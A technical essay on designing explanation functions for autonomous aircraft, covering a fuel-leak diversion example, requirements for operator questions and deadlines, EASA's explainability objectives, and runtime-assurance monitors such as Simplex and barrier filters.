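# Answering Operators' Questions Inside the Control Loop of Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems

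## What happens when an operator questions an autonomous aircraft

In an autonomous aircraft, software chooses and performs the actions of a flight, from taxiing to landing. A person still supervises it, often from a distant ground station. An operator is anyone who supervises such a system and may question or override it, including a remote pilot, a pilot on board, an air traffic controller or an inspector.

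Aircraft like this already fly among ordinary traffic. In 2026 Joby Aviation, an American aircraft company, flew a converted Cessna Caravan (a small single-engined transport) across the United States in stages, a distance it put at 3,199 miles. AVweb's *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast* reports that the safety pilot on board made no control inputs, that the aircraft changed its route around thunderstorms, and that its remote supervisors were up to 2,323 miles away. *'First' trans-USA autonomous flight* (Case) reports that the pilot on the ground stayed in charge and could update the flight plan and talk to air traffic controllers over the aircraft's standard radios. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) describes a further demonstration of autonomous cargo operations, this one backed by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

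An operator in a ground station cannot feel a vibration or look out at the wing, so if the aircraft turns away from its destination, the operator will naturally ask why. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA memorandum on the promises and problems of cockpit computers, lists as an open question whether an automatic system that changes an aircraft's configuration should tell the operator the reason. Building a function that answers is difficult mainly because the aircraft must keep flying while the operator waits, and because the question may affect what the aircraft should do next.

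### A falling fuel gauge

In an invented example, an uncrewed cargo aircraft is flying to airport A when its left fuel gauge starts to fall faster than the engine's consumption can explain. The onboard software assigns a probability of 0.80 to a fuel leak and 0.20 to a faulty gauge, and diverts the aircraft to airport B, which is nearer. The remote operator asks, "Why B rather than A?" and a little later, "Does the roll trim show the left wing getting lighter?"

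Roll trim is the steady correction that holds the wings level. This aircraft stores fuel in its wings, so a leak on the left makes the left wing lighter. That wing then tends to rise, and the autopilot has to hold more and more correction against it. A broken gauge doesn't change the wing's weight, so the trim provides an independent check on the gauge.

### One turn of the control loop

The control loop is the repeating cycle in which the system senses, decides and acts. Treating estimation as a separate step between sensing and deciding helps here, because the doubt in this case arises in estimation.

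On each pass, the software reads the fuel gauges, engine instruments, airspeed, position and other data. These readings can be ambiguous. A falling fuel reading, for example, can come from a tank that is losing fuel or from a sensor that has failed. Estimation turns the readings into hypotheses, which are beliefs about the world or the aircraft, and gives each one a probability, such as the 0.80 and the 0.20.

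To decide, the software then draws up possible plans, projects each one forward and checks it against constraints. A plan must respect a hard constraint but may break a soft one with a penalty. Wiener and Curry give a simple example of the arithmetic. An aircraft flying at 200 miles per hour is 100 miles from its destination and burns 100 gallons an hour. It needs 50 gallons for the remaining half hour but has only 40, so it cannot get there.

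In their example, the 40 gallons is a reading. In the cargo aircraft, the fuel figure depends on which hypothesis is true. Suppose that a leak would leave too little fuel to reach A with the required reserve, that a gauge fault would leave plenty, and that B is within reach either way. A flight to A then keeps the reserve only if the gauge is faulty, which has probability 0.20, while a flight to B keeps it under both hypotheses. With the reserve as a hard constraint, the software rules out A. It diverts without being certain that there is a leak, so an answer such as "there is a fuel leak" would misstate the reason.

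In the last step, the system turns the chosen plan into a series of steering and power commands, the aircraft responds, and the next set of readings shows the result.

These cycles run at very different speeds. Wiener and Curry, following an earlier paper by Johannsen, describe nested control loops. The innermost loops damp out oscillations too fast for a human pilot to handle. The next loops hold direction and altitude, then come those for navigation, and the outermost loop handles occasional large decisions, such as diverting to another airport. The operator's first question is about the outermost loop, and the inner loops cannot pause while the system answers it.

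Wiener and Curry predicted that those outermost decisions would always stay with the pilot, for reasons including complexity, software cost, legal liability and social pressure. The computer would present alternatives and the human would choose. That prediction has not held. In December 2025 a King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing out of Aspen, and its emergency system, Garmin Autoland, selected an airport and navigated to it. This was the first real-world activation of Autoland, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*.

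### The monitor, the explainer and the decision state

The software that weighs hypotheses and compares plans is complicated, and nobody can test it in every situation it may encounter. Designers therefore often add a simpler, separately built monitor, an arrangement engineers call runtime assurance. The monitor checks each proposed action against safety limits and can replace it with a safe action from a trusted backup. In the cargo aircraft, the monitor might block a descent into terrain, but it does not assess whether the gauge is broken.

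The explainer is the component that answers the operator's questions. In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) write that it would have to state which alternatives the system considered, give the reasons for its choice, report how events departed from the plan, and put all of this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise. Their main example is a robot that completes a military mission and then answers questions in a debriefing. They think that accounting for a long mission afterwards is far more difficult than explaining single choices as they arise. That may well be right in terms of computation, but an explainer running in flight can disturb the mission, a risk that a debriefing avoids.

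To answer truthfully, the explainer needs to consult the decision state, which comprises the inputs, hypotheses, constraints, options and scores that produced the current decision. In the cargo aircraft, it includes the gauge readings, the two probabilities, the fuel reserve, options A and B, and how each option fared. Langley and colleagues ask for much the same record, which they call episodic memory. It contains the states, actions and values considered during planning, together with the reasons for each selection. If the software discards the rejected options after choosing one, the explainer can only reconstruct what counted against A.

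### NASA's Autonomy Operating System

Everything in the case is close to what engineers have already built. NASA's Autonomy Operating System is a software platform for uncrewed aircraft. *Autonomy Operating System for UAVs* (Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the basis for a "Pilot-in-a-Box" that could eventually fly without a ground crew and talk with air traffic control. *Overview of the PLEXIL Plan Execution Technology and its Applications* (Dalal, 2019) describes the project more modestly, as a feasibility study.

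*Design Considerations for a Variable Autonomy Executive for UAS in the NAS*, by Lowry, Bajwa and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the aircraft's decision-making. Once a second, a diagnostic program labels each subsystem normal, abnormal or ambiguous. A program called Decision Maker works out how a fault has degraded the aircraft, projects the effect along the planned route, scores the alternatives and passes the best feasible plan to another program to execute. The programs share a time-stamped database of logical statements, which contains much of what a decision state requires.

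Their worked scenario closely resembles the fuel case. Shortly after take-off, a small fixed-wing aircraft registers unusually high current on its left side. The cause might be a jammed control surface or a bad current sensor. Gentle test manoeuvres suggest the fault is in the left elevator, so the aircraft can no longer climb as steeply and its battery will drain faster. The planned route requires a steep climb over mountains, and going around them would use extra battery charge. Decision Maker finds no feasible way to the original destination and diverts to another airport.

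The team ran this scenario in simulation with the full flight software. They also flew a real multi-rotor drone through an analogous scenario, in which a failed altimeter forced a new plan. These tests support the claim that software can make such a decision on board, but they provide little evidence of how often the decision would be right. Lowry and colleagues say that the system has only a fraction of the knowledge a pilot needs. It can read back clearances, report traffic in sight and request permission to land, but the paper describes no way for it to tell a controller why the aircraft diverted.

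### Being told and being heeded

People often call an operator like the one in the cargo case a "human in the loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object that the phrase now makes systems seem safe even when no one has shown what the human contributes. They say it conflates information loops with control loops. In an information loop, a person receives information but does not normally have to act on it, like someone copied into an email. In a control loop, readings come from the sensors and instructions go back to the actuators, usually changing what the machine does. Their model of a real human in the loop is a 1978 drawing of a remotely operated machine whose control circuit extends to include a human supervisor.

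Older research on cockpits supports the distinction. Wiener and Curry treated automation of control, in which the pilot watches the computer, as independent from automation of monitoring, in which the computer watches the pilot. Wilson and colleagues also cite Endsley and Kiris, who wrote in 1995 about the poor performance of people "out of the loop", by which they mainly meant people who had lost track of the situation. An operator may have full authority to override and still be out of the loop in that sense. Conversely, some well-informed operators have no means of changing anything.

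Wilson and colleagues criticize systems such as medical triage, which they say have no return path at all. An aircraft does have one, but the explainer may not be part of it. An explainer that only displays reasons gives the operator an information loop, whatever the rest of the aircraft does. It is part of the return path only if something the operator says to it could lead to a different action.

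Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. These studies come from many fields and do not settle what happens in a ground station, but they are a reason not to let every doubtful remark from the operator change what the aircraft does.

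### Commands, information and questions

A command such as "Continue to A" names an action, which the software can check and then carry out or reject. In NASA's system, for example, when a controller says "enter downwind midfield", the language software turns the words into a logical statement, and the navigation program amends the route.

If an operator says "That gauge gave false readings yesterday," the statement provides information without naming an action. The aircraft should use it in the estimation step to raise the probability of a gauge fault, which may or may not change its decision.

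A question fits neither pattern. Taken literally, "Why B rather than A?" is a request for a reason, and the aircraft can give one and fly on. But the operator may use the same words because the diversion looks wrong, perhaps because of something about B that the aircraft has no data on. The roll trim question can be read as a request for a yes-or-no reading, but it also shows that the operator doubts the gauge, and it points to evidence that could separate the two hypotheses. If the software never used the trim to reach its 0.80, an explainer that only reports the trim value answers the question correctly but does not address the operator's doubt or use the trim to test the hypotheses.

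People also miss the point of such questions. In December 1972, an Eastern Airlines crew near Miami was busy with a landing-gear light that would not come on and did not notice that the aircraft had begun to descend. According to the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011*, the approach controller saw 900 feet on his display for a flight that should have been at 2,000. He asked, "How are things comin' along out there?" but did not mention altitude. He knew that the equipment sometimes gave false readings and believed that this was one. The crew took the call as routine and requested a return to the airport, and the aircraft hit the ground during the turn. The FAA believes a properly worded intervention might have prevented the accident. Clearer questions from operators would help an autonomous aircraft too, but its designers cannot count on getting them.

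### Two ways for an answer to do harm

Answering a question can delay or disturb control. To explain properly why the planner didn't choose A, the explainer may have to work out what a flight to A would now involve. This is the same kind of computation the planner is doing, possibly on the same processor. Operators are also most likely to ask when something has gone wrong, which is when the software is busiest. They may expect a quick answer. In an informal survey that Lowry and colleagues mention, controllers handling traffic near airports expected pilots to respond within three seconds. Questions can also disturb the decision itself, since an aircraft that turned back towards A whenever the operator expressed doubt would burn fuel that it may not have. A long exchange about a fuel gauge could also distract a supervisor from other problems, just as the Eastern crew lost track of their altitude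 while absorbed in a diagnosis.

The other danger is a fluent answer that gives the wrong reason for the current decision. Suppose the explainer replies that the weather at A is getting worse. That may be true, and a sensible reason to divert, but it is not why this aircraft diverted. A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of the decision. The Autoland flight shows how easily a stated reason can differ from the real one. In King Air Magazine's transcript, its automatic radio call announced "pilot incapacitation" and an emergency landing in 19 minutes. A loss of cabin pressure had triggered the system, and the two pilots had put on their oxygen masks at once. According to AVweb, the head of the company that operated the aircraft said the messages led to false early reports that the pilots could not fly it. Nobody had asked that system a question, and the message did not alter the flight.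 In the cargo case an untrue answer could do more damage, because an operator who believes that weather caused the diversion has no reason to ask about the roll trim.

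## Setting the requirements: which questions, for whom, and how fast

Before designers can build an explainer for the cargo aircraft, they have to write down which types of questions it must answer. If they leave out a type, an operator will eventually ask that kind of question and get no useful reply, but supporting every type requires computations that the aircraft may be unable to finish in flight.

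To write the requirements, the designers first list the people who may question the aircraft, and then the decisions those people may question. For each decision, they choose the types of question the explainer will accept, and for each type they set a deadline and a level of detail for the answer.

### Who asks, and about what

The remote operator can override the diversion and wants to know whether to do so. An air traffic controller has to fit an unexpected arrival into the other traffic and mostly needs to know where the aircraft is going and how urgent the problem is. An inspector who examines the aircraft after landing wants to know whether the software reasoned properly.

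In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop before hitting a pedestrian. Follow-up questions eventually show that the image software had failed to recognise a person carrying packages, so the car prioritised avoiding the vehicles around it. An investigation like that can take days, but the remote operator of the cargo aircraft needs an answer within minutes in order to act.

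Most of the aircraft's decisions are small corrections to its controls, which nobody will ask about in flight. To find the decisions people will question, designers can use a method that Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer describe in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020). They were working with firefighters in South Bend, Indiana, to develop DroneResponse, a system in which several drones search a river for a drowning person under human supervision. They wrote 17 "probing questions" for designers to put to future users. Four are about explanations: in what concrete situations people would require the drone to explain itself, why they need an explanation at that point, what information it should contain, and when someone might override the decision because of the explanation and what the override would look like.

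In the fuel case, the operator may want an explanation whenever the aircraft changes its destination, because the change is unexpected. The explanation might need to contain the two hypotheses, their probabilities, the fuel reserve and the options. The operator might override the diversion after learning that it was based on a gauge with a history of false readings.

The question about overrides is the most useful of the four, because designers must say what an operator could do with an explanation in order to answer it. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, a person can intervene in three ways, by adding information, issuing a command or changing a permission ("do not divert without my approval"). Each automated decision produces a rationale, which the software can later turn into an explanation. Asking a question only retrieves that rationale and does not count as an intervention. The designers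 of the cargo aircraft would have to decide for themselves whether a question alone can trigger a new review of the evidence.

The method also helps uncover decisions that designers might not think to list. For example, most drones return to their launch point when the battery runs low. In discussions with the US Navy about sailors lost overboard, the team identified an exception. If a drone has found the victim and no other help is nearby, it should land in the water and serve as a beacon. A supervisor who sees that the drone's battery is low and that it isn't returning will want an explanation.

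The evidence for the method is thin. Agrawal and colleagues tried it retrospectively on a firefighting scenario, answering their own questions from what they had learned in earlier brainstorming sessions. They had not yet used it in live sessions with users or put the resulting designs on drones. None of their four questions about explanations covers how soon the answer must arrive, which in flight often decides whether the answer is useful.

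### Types of question, and what each one requires

Five of the six question types below come from Winikoff's list of the questions an autonomous system should accept. The six types differ greatly in how much work the software must do to answer them.

"Why are you diverting?" is the simplest question to answer. The explainer has to find the constraint that ruled out the old plan and the hypotheses that made the constraint matter. A good answer would cite the reserve rule and the 0.20 probability that a flight to A would satisfy it. If the software has stored its decision state, the explainer has nothing new to calculate. The hard part is choosing the two or three inputs the operator needs from the hundreds that fed into the decision.

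"Why B rather than A?" is a contrastive question, which names what the aircraft did and what the operator expected instead. Winikoff cites social science research which found that people usually ask for explanations in this form, even when they leave the alternative unspoken. To answer, the explainer compares the two options on every constraint and score and reports where they differ. The answer should therefore say that B keeps the reserve under both hypotheses and A under only one, but leave out the weather if it is equally good at both airports. When the operator asks only "Why B?", the explainer also has to work out which alternative the operator has in mind, which may be A or some airport C that is closer than either.

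An operator who asks "Why don't you slow down to save fuel?" names an action that the planner may never have considered. Software can keep track of which component chose an action it took. For an action it did not take, Winikoff notes, the explainer has to establish how that action might have been chosen. Unless the system stored its rejected alternatives, the explainer has to explore what would have happened. In the cargo aircraft, that means building a plan for a slower flight to A and testing it in a dry run on a copy of the decision state. If the planner had never considered slowing down, a truthful answer has to include that fact, because a reason worked out after the question cannot have been the reason for the decision.

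"Why do you believe there is a leak?" is about estimation, so the explainer has to show how much each piece of evidence contributed to the 0.80, rather than compare airports. Suppose leaks and gauge faults are equally common on this aircraft and the software considers no other cause. A probability of 0.80 then means the observed fall in the reading is four times as likely with a leak as with a faulty gauge. The answer should give both the starting assumption and the factor of four, because the operator may have reason to dispute either. It should also mention relevant evidence that the software did not use, such as the roll trim.

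An operator who asks "What if you head back towards A for ten minutes while we check the gauge?" wants a prediction. Winikoff distinguishes these "what if" questions, where the operator proposes a change and asks what would happen, from contrastive questions, where the operator names two outcomes and asks what made the difference. To answer a "what if" question, the explainer has to copy the decision state, make the change and project the flight forward. It must do this once for each hypothesis, because flying away from B for ten minutes may be harmless if the gauge is faulty but put B out of reach if there is a leak.

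Winikoff's list omits the question "What would change your mind?", but he describes answers that would suit it, such as telling a rejected loan applicant that a higher salary would have led to approval. To answer it, the explainer starts from the other decision and searches for the smallest change that would produce it. Suppose the aircraft may fly to A only if the probability of keeping the reserve is at least 0.95. The probability of a leak would then have to fall from 0.80 to 0.05, which moves the odds from 4 to 1 in favour of a leak to 19 to 1 against. The new evidence would have to be 4 × 19 = 76 times as likely with a faulty gauge as with a leak. Roll trim that stays flat while the gauge shows the tank emptying might be strong enough evidence, but a report that the gauge misbehaved yesterday probably isn't.

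The requirement should restrict this search to things the operator could observe, supply or permit. A smaller fuel reserve, for example, would also make A acceptable, but the operator may have no authority to reduce it.

The operator's other question in the running case, "Does the roll trim show the left wing getting lighter?", fits none of the six types well. The closest match is the basic informational questions that Winikoff adds to his list, such as "what is this?" and "how does this work?". Because the operator is also doubting the gauge, the requirements should have the system report the trend in the trim since the gauge began to fall and whether the 0.80 already takes the trim into account.

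### EASA's objectives for explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written the most detailed official guidance on what explanations in aviation should achieve. Its Concept Paper Issue 02 (March 2024) sets objectives for companies seeking approval for machine-learning systems.

The objectives depend on how much authority the human user keeps. At Level 1 the system supplies information (1A) or helps the user decide (1B), and the user has full authority. At Level 2A the system can decide and act automatically, but the user can check and override everything it does. At Level 2B the system makes some decisions with relative independence, so the user has only partial authority but can still intervene in every action. At Level 3A the user can override the system only after an alert, when safety requires it, and at Level 3B there is no user.

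EASA expects the need for explanation to grow along this scale and then disappear at Level 3B, where there is nobody to receive explanations during the flight. At Level 1A, the existing rules for cockpit displays are enough. At Level 2B, the user needs explanations to negotiate with the system, and at Level 3A, to know when to override it.

The cargo aircraft would probably count as Level 2B if its operator watches it continuously and may step in at any point. If the same person supervised ten aircraft and could intervene only after an alert, it would be Level 3A. EASA's example of 3A is someone who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. Issue 02 gives no objectives for Level 3, yet EASA tells companies unsure of their level to assume the higher one. Issue 02 also covers only machine learning. A planner that reasons from logical statements, like the one in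 NASA's Autonomy Operating System, would fall outside it unless some part, perhaps the leak estimator, had learned from data.

Eight objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-17, cover explanations during operation. The company must determine whether the user needs an explanation for each relevant output (EXP-10) and present explanations clearly and unambiguously (EXP-11). Explanations must also be relevant, which EASA defines as allowing the recipient to judge whether the decision was appropriate (EXP-12).

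EASA suggests six kinds of content that could make an explanation relevant: the system's goal, the assumptions behind its training, its reasoning and the weight of each factor, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-offs it made, and the sources of its data. In the fuel case the sources may matter most, because an answer that lists the left gauge and the engine instruments as its sources lets an alert operator notice that the trim is missing. EASA's example is two pilots who need to know whether they got their weather information from the same source.

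The level of detail should suit the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system (EXP-13). Users should be able to adjust it where the system allows (EXP-14). EASA acknowledges that a long explanation takes effort to absorb, while a very short one may not inform the user. Winikoff's proposal to give answers in parts offers a way around this problem. The explainer first gives a short answer, such as "A fails the reserve rule if there is a leak", and the operator can then ask about either half.

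EXP-15 requires the company to define when explanations will be available, and EXP-16 requires that users can get an explanation, or more detail, on request. Some information should come before the action. For example, EASA says a system that can lower the undercarriage should inform the crew first, because the change affects the aircraft's performance. A diversion affects the flight at least as much, so the cargo aircraft should announce it, with a short reason, before turning. Many operators would then skip the simple "why" question and ask harder ones.

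EASA also states that in a time-critical situation the user neither needs nor would benefit from a real-time explanation. Yet in its advice on detail, it says that users in more time-critical situations will need concise explanations to follow what the system is doing. Both statements can be right if "time-critical" covers very different lengths of time. An operator cannot read anything useful during a five-second turn to avoid a collision, but a diversion that stays reversible for several minutes leaves time for a short answer and perhaps for the operator to dispute it. The requirements should therefore state the time available for each decision in seconds or minutes instead of labelling the decision time-critical.

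Finally, the company must ensure that each explanation is valid (EXP-17). EASA provides no means of compliance for this objective, which doesn't specify whether "valid" means that the explanation reflects the actual cause of the decision, that it is still true when the user reads it, or both. The cargo aircraft needs both, and its requirements should list them separately.

### When the operator disagrees

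Further objectives for Level 2B systems go beyond explanation. Under HF-03, the system and the user should share an understanding of the situation, and EASA adds that the system should be able to modify its understanding at the user's request. HF-05 covers complex but normal operations, in which the system should propose better solutions and act on the user's rejection of a proposal. HF-06 covers abnormal operations, including system failures, so it fits the fuel case best. It requires the system to share its diagnosis, its plan and the expected consequences, and to "process and act upon arguments shared by the end user".

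These objectives would make the explainer part of the aircraft's control loop. Designers who read them too literally might let a mistaken operator set the probability of a leak to zero and turn the aircraft back towards A. In HF-07, EASA also asks for systems that detect the user's poor decisions in time-critical situations and give a warning. A system that meets all of these objectives has to accept the operator's corrections and guard against the operator's mistakes, and EASA leaves the company to work out how to distinguish the two.

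A safer requirement would define "act upon" for each kind of remark. If the operator makes an argument about the gauge, for instance, the aircraft might have to test that argument against its data, then reply with the new probability and whether the decision has changed. The aircraft would have to give this reply whether or not it accepted the argument.

Another difficulty with HF-06 is that it calls for the system to share the root cause of the problem, which the aircraft has not identified in the fuel case. The requirements should forbid the explainer from naming a leak as the cause while a faulty gauge remains a serious possibility.

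### What the law requires in late 2026

Publication alone does not make these objectives binding on manufacturers. EASA describes Issue 02 as a usable first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance. The objectives can still become compulsory for a particular aircraft through special conditions, which are requirements set for an individual project with features that the existing rules do not cover. EASA has applied its first two concept papers to certification projects in this way.

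The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is binding, but it applies to aviation indirectly. Article 108 requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it makes rules under the basic aviation safety regulation, so those requirements will reach aircraft manufacturers through aviation rules. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force in July 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it delayed the obligations for high-risk systems and also amended the aviation regulation. The aviation change was small and is described in the law as a technical correction, according to the online commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

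EASA is preparing the aviation rules in stages. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02 and list the regulations EASA intends to amend, including those on uncrewed aircraft. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the notice covers Levels 1 and 2 and that EASA planned a second notice for 2026 to apply the framework in the rules for each area of aviation. In September 2026, EASA (2026) gave Asian and Pacific aviation authorities a summary of its work that listed the first notice as still a proposal and did not mention the second.

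The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has pressed for strict rules. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the association believes that people must be able to scrutinise how an AI system produces its outputs, and that the system must remain accessible after a failure. The association considers "black box" systems unsuitable.

The guidance closest to the cargo aircraft's case is also only a draft. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, whose user may be remote or absent, and extends the guidance to symbolic AI, which would cover planners that reason from logical statements. A blog summary of its opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes a form of "remote oversight" in which a person steps in only when the system raises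 an alert. That person would start with little idea of what had been happening and would probably have more questions than someone who had watched the whole flight.

A European manufacturer can therefore treat Issue 02 as the best available guide to the coming rules, but should ask EASA which special conditions will apply to its aircraft. The FAA certifies aircraft in the United States under separate rules, so an American applicant cannot assume that meeting EASA's objectives will satisfy the FAA.

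### Deadlines and the finished table

Designers should set the deadline for an answer according to when it stops being useful. Suppose the cargo aircraft has turned towards B and, if the gauge is at fault, could still return to A with its reserve intact at any point in the next six minutes. The operator's final decision and the aircraft's check of the new route take up the last minute, which leaves 300 seconds for discussion. If the designers want to allow six exchanges, each gets 50 seconds. If the operator needs 30 of those seconds to read an answer and phrase the next question, the system has 20 seconds to respond, including any radio delay.

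Twenty seconds is therefore the limit for questions that require a dry run or a search. For answers that the explainer can look up, three seconds is a reasonable target, since controllers expected pilots to respond that quickly in an informal survey that Lowry and colleagues mention. These figures are assumptions for an invented aircraft, and a real project would need to test them with operators under a realistic workload.

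The requirements must also cover failure. If the explainer misses a deadline, the aircraft keeps flying its current plan, and the control loop never waits for an answer. The explainer sends what it has established, marks the answer as incomplete and does not fill the gap with a plausible reason. If an operator asks an unsupported type of question, the explainer should reply at once that it cannot answer and list the types it accepts.

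| Question | Who asks | Deadline | Content of the answer | If the deadline is missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Why are you diverting?" | Remote operator | 3 seconds | The reserve rule, both hypotheses with their probabilities, and the time of the decision | Repeat the short reason announced before the turn |
| "Why B rather than A?" | Remote operator | 3 seconds for the main difference, 20 for the figures | Expected fuel on arrival at A and at B, under each hypothesis | Give the main difference and mark the figures as missing |
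| "Why don't you slow down to save fuel?" | Remote operator | 20 seconds | Whether the planner considered it, and the result of a dry run if it did not | Reply "not evaluated", with no guess at a reason |
| "Why do you believe there is a leak?" | Remote operator | 3 seconds | The readings used, the weight of each, and relevant readings not used | List the readings without their weights |
| "Does the roll trim show the left wing getting lighter?" | Remote operator | 3 seconds for the trend, 20 for its effect on the probabilities | The trim since the gauge began to fall, and whether the 0.80 takes it into account | Show the raw trim readings and state that the 0.80 is unchanged |
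| "What if you head back towards A for ten minutes while we check the gauge?" | Remote operator | 20 seconds | Whether A and B would stay within reach, under each hypothesis | Reply "no result" and warn that B may go out of reach |
| "What would change your mind?" | Remote operator | 20 seconds | The smallest change the operator could observe, supply or permit that would make A acceptable | Give the required probability of a leak (0.05 or less) without the evidence that would achieve it |
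| "Why are you turning?" | Air traffic controller | 3 seconds | New destination, possible fuel leak (unconfirmed), and minutes of fuel remaining | Alert the remote operator, who answers by voice |
| "Why did you believe there was a leak?" | Inspector, after landing | Before the next flight | The full decision state, including rejected options and every question asked in flight | Keep the aircraft on the ground and preserve the record |

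## Separating control, monitoring and explanation

The functions that fly the cargo aircraft, check its commands and answer the operator run at different speeds, differ in complexity and do different amounts of harm when they fail, which is a reason to separate them. Combining them in one program would take less work and give the explainer easy access to everything it needs.

The control loops that keep the wings level need a new command many times a second, and a monitor has to check each command before the next one is due. The requirements for the cargo aircraft allow the explainer up to 20 seconds to answer a hard question, which is too slow for software in the path between a sensor and a control surface.

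A monitor is useful only if engineers can test it more thoroughly than the software it checks. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, point out that learned software is fundamentally stochastic and gets its behaviour mainly from data, whereas conventional software is essentially deterministic and follows written instructions. A leak estimator trained on past flights would be hard to certify for both reasons, but a monitor that compares the aircraft's height with a terrain map can be short, conventional code. The explainer may be the most complicated program of all, particularly if it uses a language model to interpret the operator's words.

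A bad command can crash the aircraft, whether it comes from the controller or from a faulty monitor that replaces a safe command with an unsafe one. A monitor that fails to step in does no damage until the controller also issues a bad command. If the explainer stops working, the operator loses a source of information but the flight continues. A false answer, however, can lead the operator to make a harmful override. Aviation authorities demand more evidence for software whose failure does more harm. If a fault in the explainer could overwrite the planner's memory, the manufacturer would need as much evidence for the explainer as for the planner, and such evidence would be very hard to produce for a language model.

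### How a monitor limits a controller

The idea of guarding a complicated controller with a simple one is older than neural networks in aircraft. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller normally runs the system and a simpler, thoroughly verified one stands by. A decision module switches to the simple controller well before any limit is broken, while that controller can still bring the system back to safety. The standards body ASTM International turned this approach into an aviation standard, F3269. The 2017 version covered uncrewed aircraft with functions too complex to certify by ordinary means, and a 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general.

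*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways for a monitor to step in. A switching monitor performs a pre-planned safety manoeuvre and then returns control. A latched monitor keeps control for longer, until a specified condition is met. A filtering monitor changes the controller's command as little as it can. If the controller outputs the command u_des, the filter outputs the command u that minimises ‖u_des − u‖² while satisfying a set of barrier constraints. A barrier constraint limits how fast the aircraft may approach a boundary, and the limit tightens as the boundary gets closer.

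Suppose h is the cargo aircraft's height in metres above its lowest safe altitude, and the constraint requires h to change at a rate of at least −0.1h metres per second. At 100 metres the aircraft may descend at up to 10 metres per second, at 20 metres it may descend at up to 2, and at zero it may not descend at all. If the planner requests a descent of 12 metres per second at 100 metres, the filter commands 10. A real design also has to allow for momentum. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at a permitted distance from another but closing too fast to stop in time.

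A filter disrupts the flight less than a switch does, but its effects are harder to explain. The planner's records show a descent at 12 metres per second while the aircraft descends at 10, and nothing visibly takes over from the planner.

### Who receives what

Hobbs and colleagues traced every signal in a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash. A neural network would fly an aircraft into formation with a crewed leader, and a filter would keep it from colliding with the leader or leaving the permitted airspace. The test aircraft would be the X-62 VISTA (a modified F-16) or a Learjet. Both carry a safety pilot.

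On each cycle, the network generates a command, and the filter passes it on or alters it. A control selector then sends the airframe either the filtered command or the safety pilot's. A separate envelope protection monitor controls the selector. The monitor switches it to the pilot's command if a quantity such as roll angle or structural load leaves its permitted range, or if the pilot asks for control. The pilot supplies a backup command continuously, so the selector can switch to it at any time.

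| Part | Receives | Sends |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network controller | Aircraft positions and state; settings from the crew | Desired command to the filter; status, faults and an explanation of its plan to the crew; inputs and outputs to the recorder |
| Filter | Aircraft positions and state; desired command; risk level and on/off setting from the crew | Safe command to the selector; status to the crew; inputs and outputs to the recorder |
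| Envelope protection monitor | Aircraft positions and state; the pilot's request to take control | Choice of pilot or filter to the selector; status to the crew |
| Control selector | Filtered command; pilot's command; choice from the envelope monitor | One command to the airframe; its current selection to the crew |
| Safety pilot and test engineer | Aircraft positions and state; status of all four parts above; the view outside | Pilot's command to the selector; request for control to the envelope monitor; settings to the controller and filter |

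The explanation of the plan goes to the crew and can affect the aircraft only if a person acts on it. It comes from the network, so it can only explain the command that the network proposed. If the filter has changed that command, the crew has to combine the explanation with the filter's status to understand what the aircraft is doing. An explainer for the cargo aircraft should combine the two for the operator.

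The team examined these signals with systems theoretic process analysis, a method that looks for accidents caused by unsafe interactions as well as by broken parts. For each signal, the analyst asks what would happen if it were sent in the wrong circumstances, not sent, sent too early or too late, stopped too soon, or continued for too long. Through this analysis, the team found that it needed several of the feedback signals, including the explanation of the plan. But the published hazard tables, which the team calls work in progress, contain no analysis of the explanation or of the settings that the crew can send back to the network.

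They do cover similar signals. A voice message from the leader can distract both pilots if it is unnecessary, too long or premature, and one that is too short can leave the other pilot unable to act. If the envelope monitor reports the wrong status, the pilot may take control needlessly or fail to notice that the aircraft needs flying. The cargo aircraft's explainer could cause all of these problems. For example, an accurate answer that arrives after airport A is out of reach is a timing failure.

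The tables also show a weakness that would be worse in an uncrewed aircraft. The network, the filter and the envelope monitor all use the same report of the aircraft's state. If a sensor error corrupts that report, the controller may choose an unsafe command and the filter may approve it. Hobbs and colleagues rely on the safety pilot to catch such errors by checking the instruments and looking out of the window. The cargo aircraft's operator can't look outside, so the aircraft needs a second source of state data on board.

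### One recorder or several

In the Have Leash design, the recorder stores data for analysis after the flight. An explainer needs similar data during the flight, and published designs differ in where they collect it.

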